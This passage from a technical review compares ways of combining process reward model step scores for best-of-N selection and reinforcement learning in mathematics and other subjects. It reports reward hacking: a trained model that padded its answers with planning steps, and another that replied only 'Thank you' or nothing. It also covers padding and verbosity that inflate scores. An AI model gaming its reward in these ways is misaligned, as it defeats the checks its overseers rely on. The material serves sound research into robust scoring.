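| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and judge agree | 68.5 | **69.3** | 69.2 | **70.7** | **70.7** | 70.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | Not stated | **65.0** | 64.2 | 64.5 | 67.7 | **68.8** | 68.3 |
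| Skywork-PRM-7B | Not stated | **65.6** | 64.8 | 64.6 | 67.7 | **69.2** | 68.4 |
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Final answers | 58.8 | 61.6 | **62.5** | 67.9 | 67.7 | **69.5** |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Final answers | 58.9 | 62.0 | **63.0** | 68.0 | 67.7 | **69.6** |

These averages don't support the claim about Monte Carlo labels. Using the last score was the best rule for only one of the four PRMs trained on such labels when the 7B model generated the solutions, and for none when the 72B model did. On three Chinese-language tests in the same appendix, it was best for none of the four with the 7B generator and for one with the 72B generator. It was the same PRM in both cases, one that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the Math-Shepherd data.

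The results for human labels fit better. On the seven benchmarks, the PRM trained on PRM800K did worse with the last score than with the product or the minimum, whichever model wrote the candidates. On the Chinese tests, however, the last score did best with the 72B generator, at 83.3% against 82.4% for the product and 82.3% for the minimum. The appendix does not include a PRM trained only on judge labels. The closest are the two PRMs trained on solutions for which the judge and Monte Carlo labels agreed about the error. Both did best with the product, except in one case where the last score tied with it.

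The labels used to train a PRM can't be the whole reason one rule beats another, because the better rule for both Skywork models changed with the generator while the labels stayed the same. With candidates from the 7B generator, the last score beat the product by about 0.8 points for both models. With candidates from the 72B generator, it lost by 1.1 and 1.5 points.

Taking the minimum step score worked best for both EurusPRMs with both generators. These results don't test the explanation, because the EurusPRMs were trained on final answers alone and their step scores are implicit rewards, computed from the ratio of two language models' probabilities.

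### How many of the differences exceed chance

Zhang and colleagues give no error margins for the comparison of rules, but the same formula gives a rough estimate of them. The benchmarks range from 272 problems in Minerva Math to 5,000 in MATH, and the average weights them equally, so Minerva Math and GaoKao 2023 En (385 problems) contribute about two-thirds of the sampling variance.

If exactly one of two rules picks a right answer on 10% of problems, the difference between their seven-benchmark averages has a standard error of about 0.44 points, so chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.9 points. The true rate of such disagreements isn't known. The threshold would be 0.6 points at a rate of 5% and 1.2 points at 20%.

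With the 0.9-point threshold, 9 of the 22 differences between the last score and the product are too large to be explained easily by chance. Eight favour the product. The ninth favours the last score by 1.1 points, and comes from the PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on Math-Shepherd data, used with the 7B generator. With the 1.2-point threshold, seven differences remain, and all favour the product.

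The benchmarks also leave little room for the choice of rule to affect accuracy. With the 7B generator, majority voting gets 96.7% on GSM8K, and at least one of the eight candidates is right for 98.1% of the problems. Because the pools are small, a rule that gives very high scores to a few bad solutions could do well here and fail at a larger N.

### One benchmark drives much of the result

The last score did especially badly on MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. The product beat it there in 20 of the 22 combinations of PRM and generator. The largest gap was for RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B with the 72B generator, where accuracy was 83.4% with the product and 67.1% with the last score. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large on about 3,000 questions. Majority voting reached 84.9%.

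The multiple-choice format may be the reason. The last step of a multiple-choice solution often just names a letter, and a PRM trained on problems with numerical answers may score that step erratically. The product would be affected less because it also includes the scores of the earlier steps. This is a guess that the published averages can't confirm.

The next table shows how many points the last score gained or lost compared with the product, first on all seven benchmarks and then without MMLU STEM. It covers the seven PRMs whose step labels are known.

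| PRM | 7B: all seven | 7B: without MMLU STEM | 72B: all seven | 72B: without MMLU STEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Monte Carlo labels* | | | | |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | −0.2 | +0.7 | −2.8 | −0.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | −1.8 | −1.2 | −1.8 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | +1.1 | +1.5 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| *Human or filtered labels* | | | | |
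| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | −1.5 | −1.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

Across all seven benchmarks, using the last score lowered accuracy by about the same amount in both groups, an average of 0.7 points with Monte Carlo labels and 0.6 with the others. Without MMLU STEM, it raised accuracy by 0.2 points in the first group and lowered it by 0.3 in the second. This matches the label-type explanation, but the effect is small. Only 3 of the 14 differences exceed the six-benchmark threshold of about 1 point, and one of those is in the opposite direction from the prediction. The match is also weaker evidence because it appears only after dropping the benchmark that hid it.

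The fairest test in the table compares the PRMs trained on Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K. Zhang and colleagues built both from the same base model, so the main difference is the training data. Switching from the product to the last score helped the Math-Shepherd PRM, which uses Monte Carlo labels, more than the PRM800K one, which uses human labels. The difference was 1.4 points with the 7B generator and 0.6 points with the 72B generator. On the Chinese tests, it was only about 0.1 points with each generator. All four differences are in the predicted direction, but only the 1.4-point difference, if any, is large enough to distinguish from chance.

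### Hard labels weaken the case for the last score

The four PRMs with Monte Carlo labels may not be a good test of the explanation, because they follow the Math-Shepherd method, which uses hard labels. With eight completions and a chance v that each one succeeds, the probability that at least one does, which makes the label 1, is

1 − (1 − v)⁸.

This is 0.57 for v = 0.1, 0.94 for v = 0.3 and 0.999 for v = 0.6. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly would give a high score to almost any step from which the completer still had a reasonable chance of success. Its scores would mostly indicate whether the solution can still succeed, which is closer to correctness than to a probability of success.

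Hard labels therefore remove most of the repeated counting that makes the product unsuitable for value scores. In the earlier example of a solution with a 0.6 chance of success after each of four steps, the product is 0.997 with hard labels and 0.13 with soft labels. The theory makes a strong prediction only for soft labels, which Snell and colleagues used.

The training procedure can make scores reflect correctness more closely. Zhang and colleagues generated Monte Carlo data in their first experiments and removed every step after the first one labelled 0. The PRM then learned from a step only if all the steps before it had a positive label, much as with the human labels in PRM800K.

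They also trained one PRM on hard labels and another on soft labels from the same data. Both had an F1 of 40.2 for finding errors on ProcessBench, but best-of-8 accuracy was 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft labels. Both accuracies were measured using the product rule, which should suit soft labels least. Part of the gap may therefore come from the aggregation rule, although 1.1 points is not much larger than a difference that could arise by chance.

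Zhang and colleagues recommend hard labels for other reasons. A correct step should get a score of 1 however difficult the rest of the problem is, and eight completions give only a rough estimate of the chance of success. After they filtered the data by agreement with a judge, models trained on hard labels were also substantially better at finding errors. The aggregation rule can't account for that result, because the test doesn't combine step scores.

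### When the final step has the lowest score

Zhang and colleagues also recorded which step in each response had the lowest score. For four open PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two EurusPRMs), it was the final step in more than 40% of responses. If every step of a ten-step solution were equally likely to have the lowest score, the share would be 10%. The share was much lower for the team's own two PRMs.

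When the final step has the lowest score, the minimum equals the last score, and the final step lowers the product more than any other step. The minimum and the product, which seem to check the whole solution, may then depend largely on the line that states the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimizing PRMs only for best-of-N accuracy has made them behave more like ORMs.

For a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, however, this pattern isn't necessarily a fault. Once a solution has stated its answer, its exact value score is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect value model would therefore give every wrong solution its lowest score at the end. The same pattern is harder to justify for correctness scores, because the first mistake can occur anywhere.

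The overlap doesn't make the rules interchangeable either. Both EurusPRMs are among the four, yet with the 7B generator, selecting by the minimum score beat selecting by the last score by 3.7 and 4.1 points, the largest gaps in the comparison. The two rules score a candidate differently only when an earlier score is lower than the last one, so giving those candidates lower scores evidently helped here.

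Best-of-N accuracy counts only final answers, so it doesn't measure whether a rule gives low scores to solutions with faulty reasoning. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Averaged over its four parts, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B found the error in 13.9% of them, the PRM trained on PRM800K in 38.2%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 58.1%. If the minimum or the product rejects such a solution because the PRM detected the error, selection accuracy can only stay the same or fall. Someone who needs sound reasoning as well as a right answer might therefore prefer a different rule from the most accurate one on these benchmarks.

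### A reward model trained without labels

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) tested the last score and the product on a PRM trained without human labels, Monte Carlo completions or known answers. They used the solutions in PRM800K without their labels. In each solution, they inserted a plus sign after every step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error. A language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, assigned a probability to each sign, and the sum of the log probabilities measured how plausible that position was for the first error.

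The model judged about 13 solutions together because joint judgments tend to be more reliable. The team then trained a PRM, called uPRM, to favour the positions that got high scores.

The label-type explanation seems to favour the product here. If rₜ is the probability uPRM gives to step t being right, its training objective defines the probability that a solution contains no error as

r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ.

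The product is thus the PRM's estimate of the probability that the whole solution is correct, but it had no clear advantage when Gadetsky and colleagues selected from eight candidates. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench over three random seeds.

| Generator | Last | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.6% | 57.8% |
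| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.1% | 42.1% |

The last score was ahead by 0.2 points on average, which Gadetsky and colleagues call a marginal advantage. Almost all of it comes from the smallest Llama model. The tied results also include small differences in opposite directions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last score was 1.0 point better on MATH-500 and 0.7 points worse on Minerva Math. Differences this small are similar to the variation between seeds.

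The last score may have done so well because the model was instructed to treat every later step as incorrect once it had found a mistake. A PRM that followed this instruction perfectly would score each step with the probability that the solution contains no error up to that point. The last score would then cover the whole solution, and the product would count the same possible error several times, as it does with value scores.

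The better rule for correctness scores therefore depends on what each score predicts. Multiplying the scores fits if each one predicts whether a step is right given that the earlier steps are, while using only the last score fits if each one predicts whether everything so far is right. Knowing whether the labels came from humans, completions or a judge isn't enough to tell which of these a score predicts.

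### Comparing reward models under different rules

The choice of rule can also distort comparisons between PRMs. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* compares six PRMs that all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Each PRM selected solutions to the MATH-500 problems among 8, 32 and 64 candidates from each of three generators. The table shows each PRM's rule and its average accuracy over these nine settings. LCA, the paper's own method, learns step scores from final answers.

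| Scorer | Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LCA | Product | 55.2% |
| SCAN | Product | 54.2% |
| MathShepherd | Product | 53.8% |
| PQM | Minimum | 52.0% |
| Majority voting | None | 50.2% |
| ImplicitPRM | Minimum | 49.6% |
| OmegaPRM | Minimum | 46.1% |

The top three PRMs all used the product, and the bottom three all used the minimum. The results can't show how much of the gap comes from the PRMs and how much from the rules. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, switching a PRM between the product and the minimum changed its average by up to 1.9 points, and neither rule was always better. An effect of that size could explain the 1.8-point gap between MathShepherd and PQM, but probably not the 9.1-point gap between LCA and OmegaPRM.

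Two rules were used because a PRM such as PQM, which is trained to rank steps, can produce scores that aren't probabilities. Multiplying such scores would make little sense, but the minimum depends only on their order. Either the minimum or the last score would have worked for every PRM in the table, though, so the PRMs could have been compared under a common rule.

The product isn't an obvious choice for LCA either. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* defines its scores as probabilities that the solution so far contains an error, and notes that the label of the complete solution follows from the last score alone. In training, LCA takes a weighted average of the error probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, with weights proportional to e^(pₜ/α). In the main experiments α = 1, so a step with an error probability of 1 gets only about 2.7 times the weight of a step with an error probability of 0. The training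 average is therefore close to a plain mean, unlike the product used for selection. The paper doesn't report results for selection with the last score or with the training average.

Using one rule for every PRM simplifies a comparison, but it can favour the PRMs that suit the rule. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the last step's score for every PRM on MATH500, with six generators and between 8 and 128 candidates. A value model trained on final answers averaged 73.9%, and a PRM trained on a fifth of PRM800K averaged 69.1%. The last score should suit the value model better, but in the Qwen team's seven-benchmark tests, using it lowered the accuracy of a PRM trained on PRM800K by less than a point. The rule therefore probably explains only a small part of the 4.8-point gap.

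The PRM that Gan and colleagues propose builds the aggregation into the model. For each step, it predicts a break probability αₜ, that the step introduces an error into valid reasoning, and a repair probability βₜ, that the step fixes an earlier error. If pₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

pₜ = pₜ₋₁ × (1 − αₜ) + (1 − pₜ₋₁) × βₜ,

starting from p₀ = 1. The last value, pₖ, is the score of the solution. If repair is impossible, every βₜ is 0 and the formula reduces to the product of the terms 1 − αₜ. The product is therefore the special case in which no error can ever be corrected.

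Gan and colleagues trained a version without repair, and its best-of-N accuracy was 73.6%, against 74.4% for the full model. Because this version was trained separately, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule as cleanly as rescoring the same solutions would. A change in pₜ₋₁ changes pₜ by a factor of 1 − αₜ − βₜ, and the median of this factor under the learned probabilities was only 0.09. At a typical step, the new score therefore depends little on the previous score and mostly on the text so far, so the model behaves much more like the last-score rule than like a product.

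In the Qwen study, the gap between two PRMs varied with the aggregation rule applied to both. On MATH, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, with eight candidates from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B by an average of 4.8 points under the product. Switching to the last score, with nothing else changed, cut the lead by two-thirds, to 1.6 points. Gadetsky and colleagues used the last score to compare the same two PRMs with the same generator on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and a 500-problem subset of MATH, and found a lead of only 0.2 points. Their candidates and test conditions were different, so the rule isn't the only possible reason for the smaller gap.

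## Tests that delete steps or optimize against the score

Aggregation rules that select about equally well on ordinary solutions may still fail in different ways. Researchers have looked for these failures by editing solutions and rescoring them, and by training a language model to raise the scores of its own solutions.

### Deleting a step from one candidate

In StrictPRMBench, Zheng tests whether a solution can win by leaving out a step. The pools contain 32 candidates per problem, which the model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote for GSM8K and MATH-500 (500 of the MATH problems). The test works as follows:

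1. A default rule picks one candidate from the pool. It is the minimum for five of the scorers and the last score for the other two.
2. Zheng deletes a step that the written argument needs, leaving the final answer unchanged.
3. The scorer rates the shortened copy from scratch. The copy takes the last place in the pool, or the second to last if the picked candidate holds the last one, so the original stays in.
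4. Each rule selects again, and Zheng records whether its choice changed.

All rules use the same candidates, scores and shortened copy, so any difference in their results comes from the rule. Five of the seven scorers are PRMs. The other two are InternLM2 reward models built to score whole answers. Zheng adapted them by scoring the solution up to each step. The table shows how often each rule's choice changed, in percent.

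| Scorer | GSM8K: product | GSM8K: geometric mean | MATH-500: product | MATH-500: geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 10.2 | 3.9 | 19.4 | 11.1 |
| Skywork-7B | 24.1 | 9.6 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| Skywork-1.5B | 22.0 | 11.6 | 21.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen-7B | 4.0 | 3.2 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| RLHFlow-8B | 4.4 | 2.8 | 12.6 | 5.2 |
| InternLM2-7B | 15.6 | 6.5 | 20.2 | 9.8 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 32.6 | 5.8 | 31.2 | 13.3 |

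The choice changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations of scorer and dataset, by 9.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 8.5 to 10.9). Eleven of the differences remain significant after correction for multiple tests. The exceptions are Qwen-7B on both datasets and RLHFlow-8B on GSM8K. The largest gap, 26.7 points, comes from an InternLM2 model not designed to score steps. Without the two InternLM2 scorers, the average gap is 7.1 points.

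When the shortened copy replaced the candidate a rule had previously selected, the rule's selection had to change whatever the copy scored. Zheng repeated the analysis without these cases, which left 4,459 of the 4,622 records. The average gap was then 9.9 points, and every remaining change was a switch to the shortened copy.

The selection also changed more often under the product than under the minimum, by 10.1 points on average, and more often than under the last score, by 12.7 points. For the five PRMs, the shortened copy was made from the minimum's first choice, so it needed only a slightly higher minimum to replace that choice. This should have made the minimum look less stable, but it was still more stable than the product.

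The evidence from the Qwen scorer is weak. In the analysis without replaced winners, the product alone changed its choice on five GSM8K problems and the geometric mean alone on none. On MATH-500 the counts were seven and one. If each such problem were equally likely to go either way, results at least this lopsided would occur with probability 0.0625 on GSM8K and 0.0703 on MATH-500. Five problems are too few to reach the usual 0.05 threshold even when all five go the same way. On the full set of records, the probabilities were 0.549 and 0.503. A pilot with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen scorer on 143 GSM8K problems was also inconclusive, with 13 changes under the product and 8 under the geometric mean.

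### Whether the changed choices were worse

When a rule switches from a solution to its shortened copy, selection accuracy doesn't change, because both have the same final answer. The deletion test measures how easily a rule comes to prefer an incomplete argument, so Zheng measured accuracy separately on the unedited pools. The table gives the number of problems out of 500 for the Qwen-7B scorer.

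| | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Product selects a right answer | 447 | 372 |
| Geometric mean selects a right answer | 447 | 369 |
| The rules select different candidates | 121 | 216 |
| of these, both right | 107 | 149 |
| of these, only the product right | 3 | 8 |
| of these, only the geometric mean right | 3 | 5 |
| of these, both wrong | 8 | 54 |

On MATH-500, the product and the geometric mean chose different candidates for 43% of the problems, but this changed whether the answer was right on only 13 problems. The product got three more problems right, a difference well within chance. The rules may still differ in accuracy, since the 95% interval runs from a 0.8-point lead for the geometric mean to a 2.0-point lead for the product.

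Two solutions with the same answer can still differ in quality. Annotators compared 200 pairs of solutions on which the rules disagreed after a deletion. A majority preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 pairs and the product's in one. A majority had no preference in 84 pairs, and the other two pairs had no majority. Zheng took these pairs from disagreements under the InternLM2 and Skywork scorers, so the proportions don't apply to ordinary pools. In 420 pairs from unedited pools, annotators had no preference in 374, preferred the product's choice in 15, and preferred the other rule's in 28.

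The scorers did penalize missing reasoning to some extent. As a control, Zheng deleted unnecessary steps, such as restatements. For every scorer and dataset, deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting an unnecessary one, by 9 to 41 points. The two kinds of deletion mostly came from different problems, which may explain part of this gap.

Zheng limits the conclusions to two mathematics datasets, one generator and one kind of edit. He has no evidence that a rule less sensitive to deletions selects more accurately on new problems. The public data don't include the rescored step scores from the main test, so other researchers can't try a new rule on them. He also withdrew several earlier claims, including results for pools of eight and a replication by three experts whose completed files turned out to be identical.

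It is unknown how often real pools contain a candidate that nearly copies a good solution but omits a necessary step. If such candidates are rare, the product's weakness will rarely matter.

### Adding steps

A deletion test targets the product's bias towards shorter solutions. Adding steps tends to lower the product and can favour other rules. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, give the formula for the mean. If a solution has k steps with a mean score of r̄, and someone inserts m steps with a mean score of q, the mean changes by

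(m ÷ (k + m)) × (q − r̄),

provided the original scores stay the same. Padding therefore helps exactly when the added steps score above the solution's average. Take the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9) and add two restatements that score 0.95 each. The mean rises from 0.825 to 0.867 and the geometric mean from 0.821 to 0.862. The product falls from 0.454 to 0.409, and the minimum stays at 0.70. A benchmark built on added steps could thus make the geometric mean look worse than the product.

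Shihab and colleagues padded solutions to GSM8K, MATH-500 and PRMBench problems with redundant restatements and checks, without changing the answers. The padding raised the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM score by more than 10% in 47.6% of the solutions. With Math-Shepherd, it lowered the correlation between score and correctness from 0.38 to 0.25. These experiments scored solutions one at a time, so they don't show how often padding would change which solution best-of-N selects. If padding raised the scores of right and wrong solutions equally, the ranking would stay the same.

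### Length bias in the step scores

Steps can differ in length as well as number, and Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *CoLD* that PRMs tend to give wordier steps higher scores. (The first author is not the Zheng of *StrictPRMBench*.) They lengthened the steps of existing solutions, either by repeating each step's text or by having a DeepSeek model rewrite it at greater length. They told the model to keep the same number of steps and any mistakes. In a manual check of 300 pairs, 95.3% kept their meaning. The longer versions consistently scored higher.

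Changing the aggregation rule can't remove the bias toward wordy solutions. The product, minimum, last score and mean all stay the same or rise when any step score rises, so inflated step scores can raise each of them. The CoLD experiments used the minimum, which doesn't change when high-scoring steps are added, and the selection still favoured wordy solutions.

CoLD instead corrects the step scores. A small second model estimates how much a step's wording inflates its score. It reads a version of the text with random noise added, which makes the meaning harder to use. The corrected score is

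(r − c) × s − α × ℓ,

where r is the PRM's score, s is the estimated bias (between 0 and 1), ℓ is the step's length in tokens, and c and α are constants. With c = 1.1, a generally good setting, r − c is always negative, so a larger estimated bias always lowers the score. For one generator, however, the best setting was 0.7. There, a larger estimated bias raises the score of any step that the PRM rates above 0.7, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of removing a bias.

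The full method also trains the PRM and the second model together, so that the PRM's scores depend less on length. The next table shows best-of-16 accuracy in percent with and without it. GSM-Plus is a variant of GSM8K that tests robustness.

| Generator | MATH-500: original PRM | MATH-500: CoLD | GSM-Plus: original PRM | GSM-Plus: CoLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 44.8 | 49.2 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
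| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 37.0 | 37.2 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| MuggleMath-13B | 30.4 | 31.4 | 59.1 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct | 85.2 | 90.4 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 89.6 | 91.6 | – | – |

The gains for the Llama generator and the two strongest models are larger than most differences between aggregation rules in the Qwen team's comparison. With Llama, the average length of the selected solutions also fell from 440 to 258 tokens. Simply subtracting a length penalty shortened them too, but left accuracy almost unchanged (44.8% on MATH-500 and 71.5% on GSM-Plus). Some verbose solutions are right, so a useful correction has to distinguish wordiness from necessary detail.

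The test pools probably exaggerate the benefit. For the three older generators, each pool held eight original solutions and eight lengthened ones, so wordiness varied more than in an ordinary pool. The correction also didn't help every PRM. When Zheng and colleagues applied it to EurusPRM-Stage1 without retraining the PRM, accuracy on MetaMath-Mistral-7B's solutions fell from 43.2% to 42.0% on MATH-500 and from 65.4% to 64.8% on GSM-Plus.

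### Training a model to raise the score

Reinforcement learning tests a scoring rule more severely than selection does, because it trains the model to write more of the kinds of solutions that score highly. Over many rounds, the model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring that its original solutions rarely exposed, which is called reward hacking.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using a PRM's step scores in such training. The standard method credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead, and steps after the worst one get no credit. In practice, PURE uses a smooth approximation that weights each step's reward rₜ in proportion to e^(−rₜ/T). With T = 0.1, the scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9) give 0.76, between the minimum of 0.70 and the mean of 0.825.

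In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM built on the human labels in PRM800K. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With the minimum step reward, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version reached 49.3%. Training on checked final answers alone gave 48.3%. The best result, 53.3%, came from combining the minimum with checked answers for a tenth of the problems.

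The sum failed because the PRM gave high scores to steps that planned or discussed the solution, so the model learned to write more of them and stopped solving the problem. A sum can also grow without limit as steps are added, while the minimum always stays within the range of the step scores. In a blog post about the same project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that they didn't use the product because their PRM can give negative rewards, which a product can't handle sensibly, and because the product shrinks towards zero in long solutions.

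The minimum only delayed reward hacking. At about step 270, the PRM's reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to reply with an irrelevant phrase such as "Thank you" or with nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its high score for the opening line could not account for the missing solution. Changing the aggregation rule does not help here, because the product, minimum, mean and last score are all equal when a response has only one step.

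The comparison in *Stop Summation* leaves out the mean, which doesn't automatically grow with length. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested the mean on medical multiple-choice questions in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. They trained on questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, without using the answers. A medical PRM scored each step, and responses without a readable final answer got no reward. The two runs differed only in whether the reward was the mean or the minimum of the step scores.

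| Rule used in training | Reward late in training | Change in accuracy from the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | close to 1.0 | −0.9 points |
| Minimum | about 0.73 to 0.75 | +8.5 points |

With the mean, the PRM gave the responses almost perfect scores, although they were slightly less accurate than before training. Fan and colleagues attribute this to dilution. If a response has one step scored 0.2 and four scored 0.9, its mean is 0.76. Adding fifteen steps scored 0.99 raises the mean to 0.93, while the minimum stays at 0.2. The reward and accuracy curves fit this explanation, but they would look the same if the model had learned phrasing that the PRM overrates in most steps. The result is good evidence that the mean can fail in training, but one dataset and one PRM are too few to show that it usually does.

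### How far the training results apply to selection

Best-of-N selection can only return responses the generator already produces. Suppose one response in 10,000 is an empty phrase that the PRM scores highly. A pool of 32 has a 0.3% chance of containing such a response, and a pool of 1,024 has a 10% chance. Training against the PRM's score can make that rare response the generator's usual output.

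There is also a limit on how far selection can shift the distribution of outputs. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives it in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1) ÷ N.

The limit grows slowly, from 2.5 for 32 candidates to 5.9 for 1,024 (with natural logarithms). It doesn't guarantee safety, because even a small shift does harm if it favours a flaw that is already common.

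A scorer's success in training doesn't reliably predict its success in selection. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N selection, but can be worse for training than a less accurate reward model. Selection depends only on how the scores rank the outputs, while training also depends on the size of the scores. In the medical experiments, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the PRM gave 74.9% accuracy across four datasets, against 70.0% for best-of-16 selection with the same PRM. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, selection did better, with 63.3% against 61.4%.

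Neither training study compared aggregation rules for selection. Cheng and colleagues used their approximate minimum to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem and got 62.6% on MATH, against 57.4% for majority voting, but they didn't try another rule on the same scores. Their results and those of Fan and colleagues are therefore only indirect evidence against using the sum or mean to select from a fixed generator. These results are more relevant if the generator was trained against the same PRM, because its candidates may then already contain the padding or phrasing that the PRM overrates.

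## Selection in other subjects, long reasoning and tool use

Nearly all the comparisons so far used mathematics problems with fairly short solutions. Researchers who work on other subjects, problems with images or agents that use tools usually report results for only one aggregation rule. Three groups did compare rules, and two of them published figures.

### Questions from 14 subjects

Zeng and colleagues compared the minimum, last and mean step scores on MMLU-Pro, which has college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 128 candidates for each of about 2,060 questions, and VersaPRM, the team's PRM trained on a judge's labels, scored the steps. The minimum did best overall for both best-of-N selection and weighted voting. The paper shows this only in a graph and doesn't give the size of the advantage.

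The PRM's training data made a large difference in some subjects. On law questions, PRMs trained on mathematics beat majority voting by at most 1.3 points, while VersaPRM beat it by 7.9 points. All the PRM results used weighted voting over 16 candidates, with the minimum as the aggregation rule.

In a similar comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a PRM from a 14-billion-parameter model on the same labelled solutions and applied four aggregation rules to its step scores. The candidates came from five generators with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows selection accuracy in percent, averaged over the generators.

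| Rule | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 58.6 | 62.1 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
| Product | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.1 | 65.2 |
| Last | 58.6 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 60.8 | 62.8 | 64.1 |

Lee and colleagues call the differences marginal. That is fair for the minimum and the product, but the mean came last in 19 of the 20 combinations of generator and pool size, and at N = 16 it was 1.4 points behind the minimum. If exactly one of two rules picks a right answer on 10% of the questions, the difference for one generator has a standard error of 0.7 points. A gap of 1.4 points across five generators is therefore probably not chance, although their results aren't independent because they all answered the same questions.

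These results cover a case missing from the Qwen team's comparison, a PRM trained only on a judge's labels. Zhang and colleagues had reported that with such PRMs the last score does worse than the product and the minimum. The same was true here, at least in larger pools. The last score tied with the minimum at N = 2 and was 0.9 points behind it at N = 16. Selection from a larger pool depends more on the highest scores, so one possible reason is that a few wrong solutions end with a step that the PRM rates very highly.

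In the Qwen team's tests on multiple-choice questions, selecting by the last step's score was up to 16 points less accurate than selecting by the product of the step scores, perhaps because the PRMs' training data had few final steps that only name a letter. The solutions here also end that way, but the PRM was trained on the same format. Selecting by the last score was never more than 1.7 points less accurate than selecting by the minimum, which fits this explanation.

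With the 70-billion-parameter generator, the PRM hardly helped under any aggregation rule. Accuracy at N = 16 ranged from 71.9% to 72.6%, compared with 72.0% for majority voting.

### Changing the reward model instead of the rule

The same experiments compared four kinds of reward model: an ordinary PRM, an ordinary ORM, and a generative version of each. The generative ORM writes a critique of the whole solution that ends with "Yes" or "No". Its score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over ten critiques.

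The generative PRM labels each step right or wrong, stops at the first wrong step, and then outputs a final verdict. In its training examples, the final verdict was "Yes" only if every step had passed. The aggregation rule is therefore built into the critique and works much like taking the minimum of the step labels.

| Method | Average accuracy at N = 16 |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | 59.1% |
| PRM with the minimum | 65.4% |
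| Generative PRM | 65.5% |
| ORM | 65.6% |
| Generative ORM | 69.2% |

Replacing the PRM with the generative ORM gained 3.8 points, nearly three times the gap between the best and worst aggregation rules, but the generative ORM took over 100 times as long per solution. The generative PRM trailed the ordinary PRM in small pools but matched it by N = 16, although Lee and colleagues describe it as uncompetitive.

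The PRM selected better than the ORM on mathematics problems, where the reward models learned from the human labels in PRM800K, but this advantage of scoring steps didn't carry over to the wider set of subjects. Noisier labels may partly explain this. When Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of the PRM800K labels, the ordinary PRM became much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

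### Problems with images

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, compared five rules on mathematics and logic problems that include an image. (This is a different Wang from the first author of *Math-Shepherd*.) Three versions of InternVL2.5, with 8, 26 and 38 billion parameters, each generated eight candidates per problem.

The team's PRM gives every step a reward Rₜ between −1 and 1. If a step relies on the image, the method multiplies its reward by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is small when the candidate's claims about the image don't match the facts that a separate model extracted from it. For example, a factor of 0.1 would change a reward of 0.8 to 0.08 and a reward of −0.8 to −0.08, both almost neutral.

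The table gives percent accuracy as a plain average over five benchmarks. The paper's own overall figures are up to about 0.5 points lower.

| Rule | How it scores a solution | 8B | 26B | 38B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
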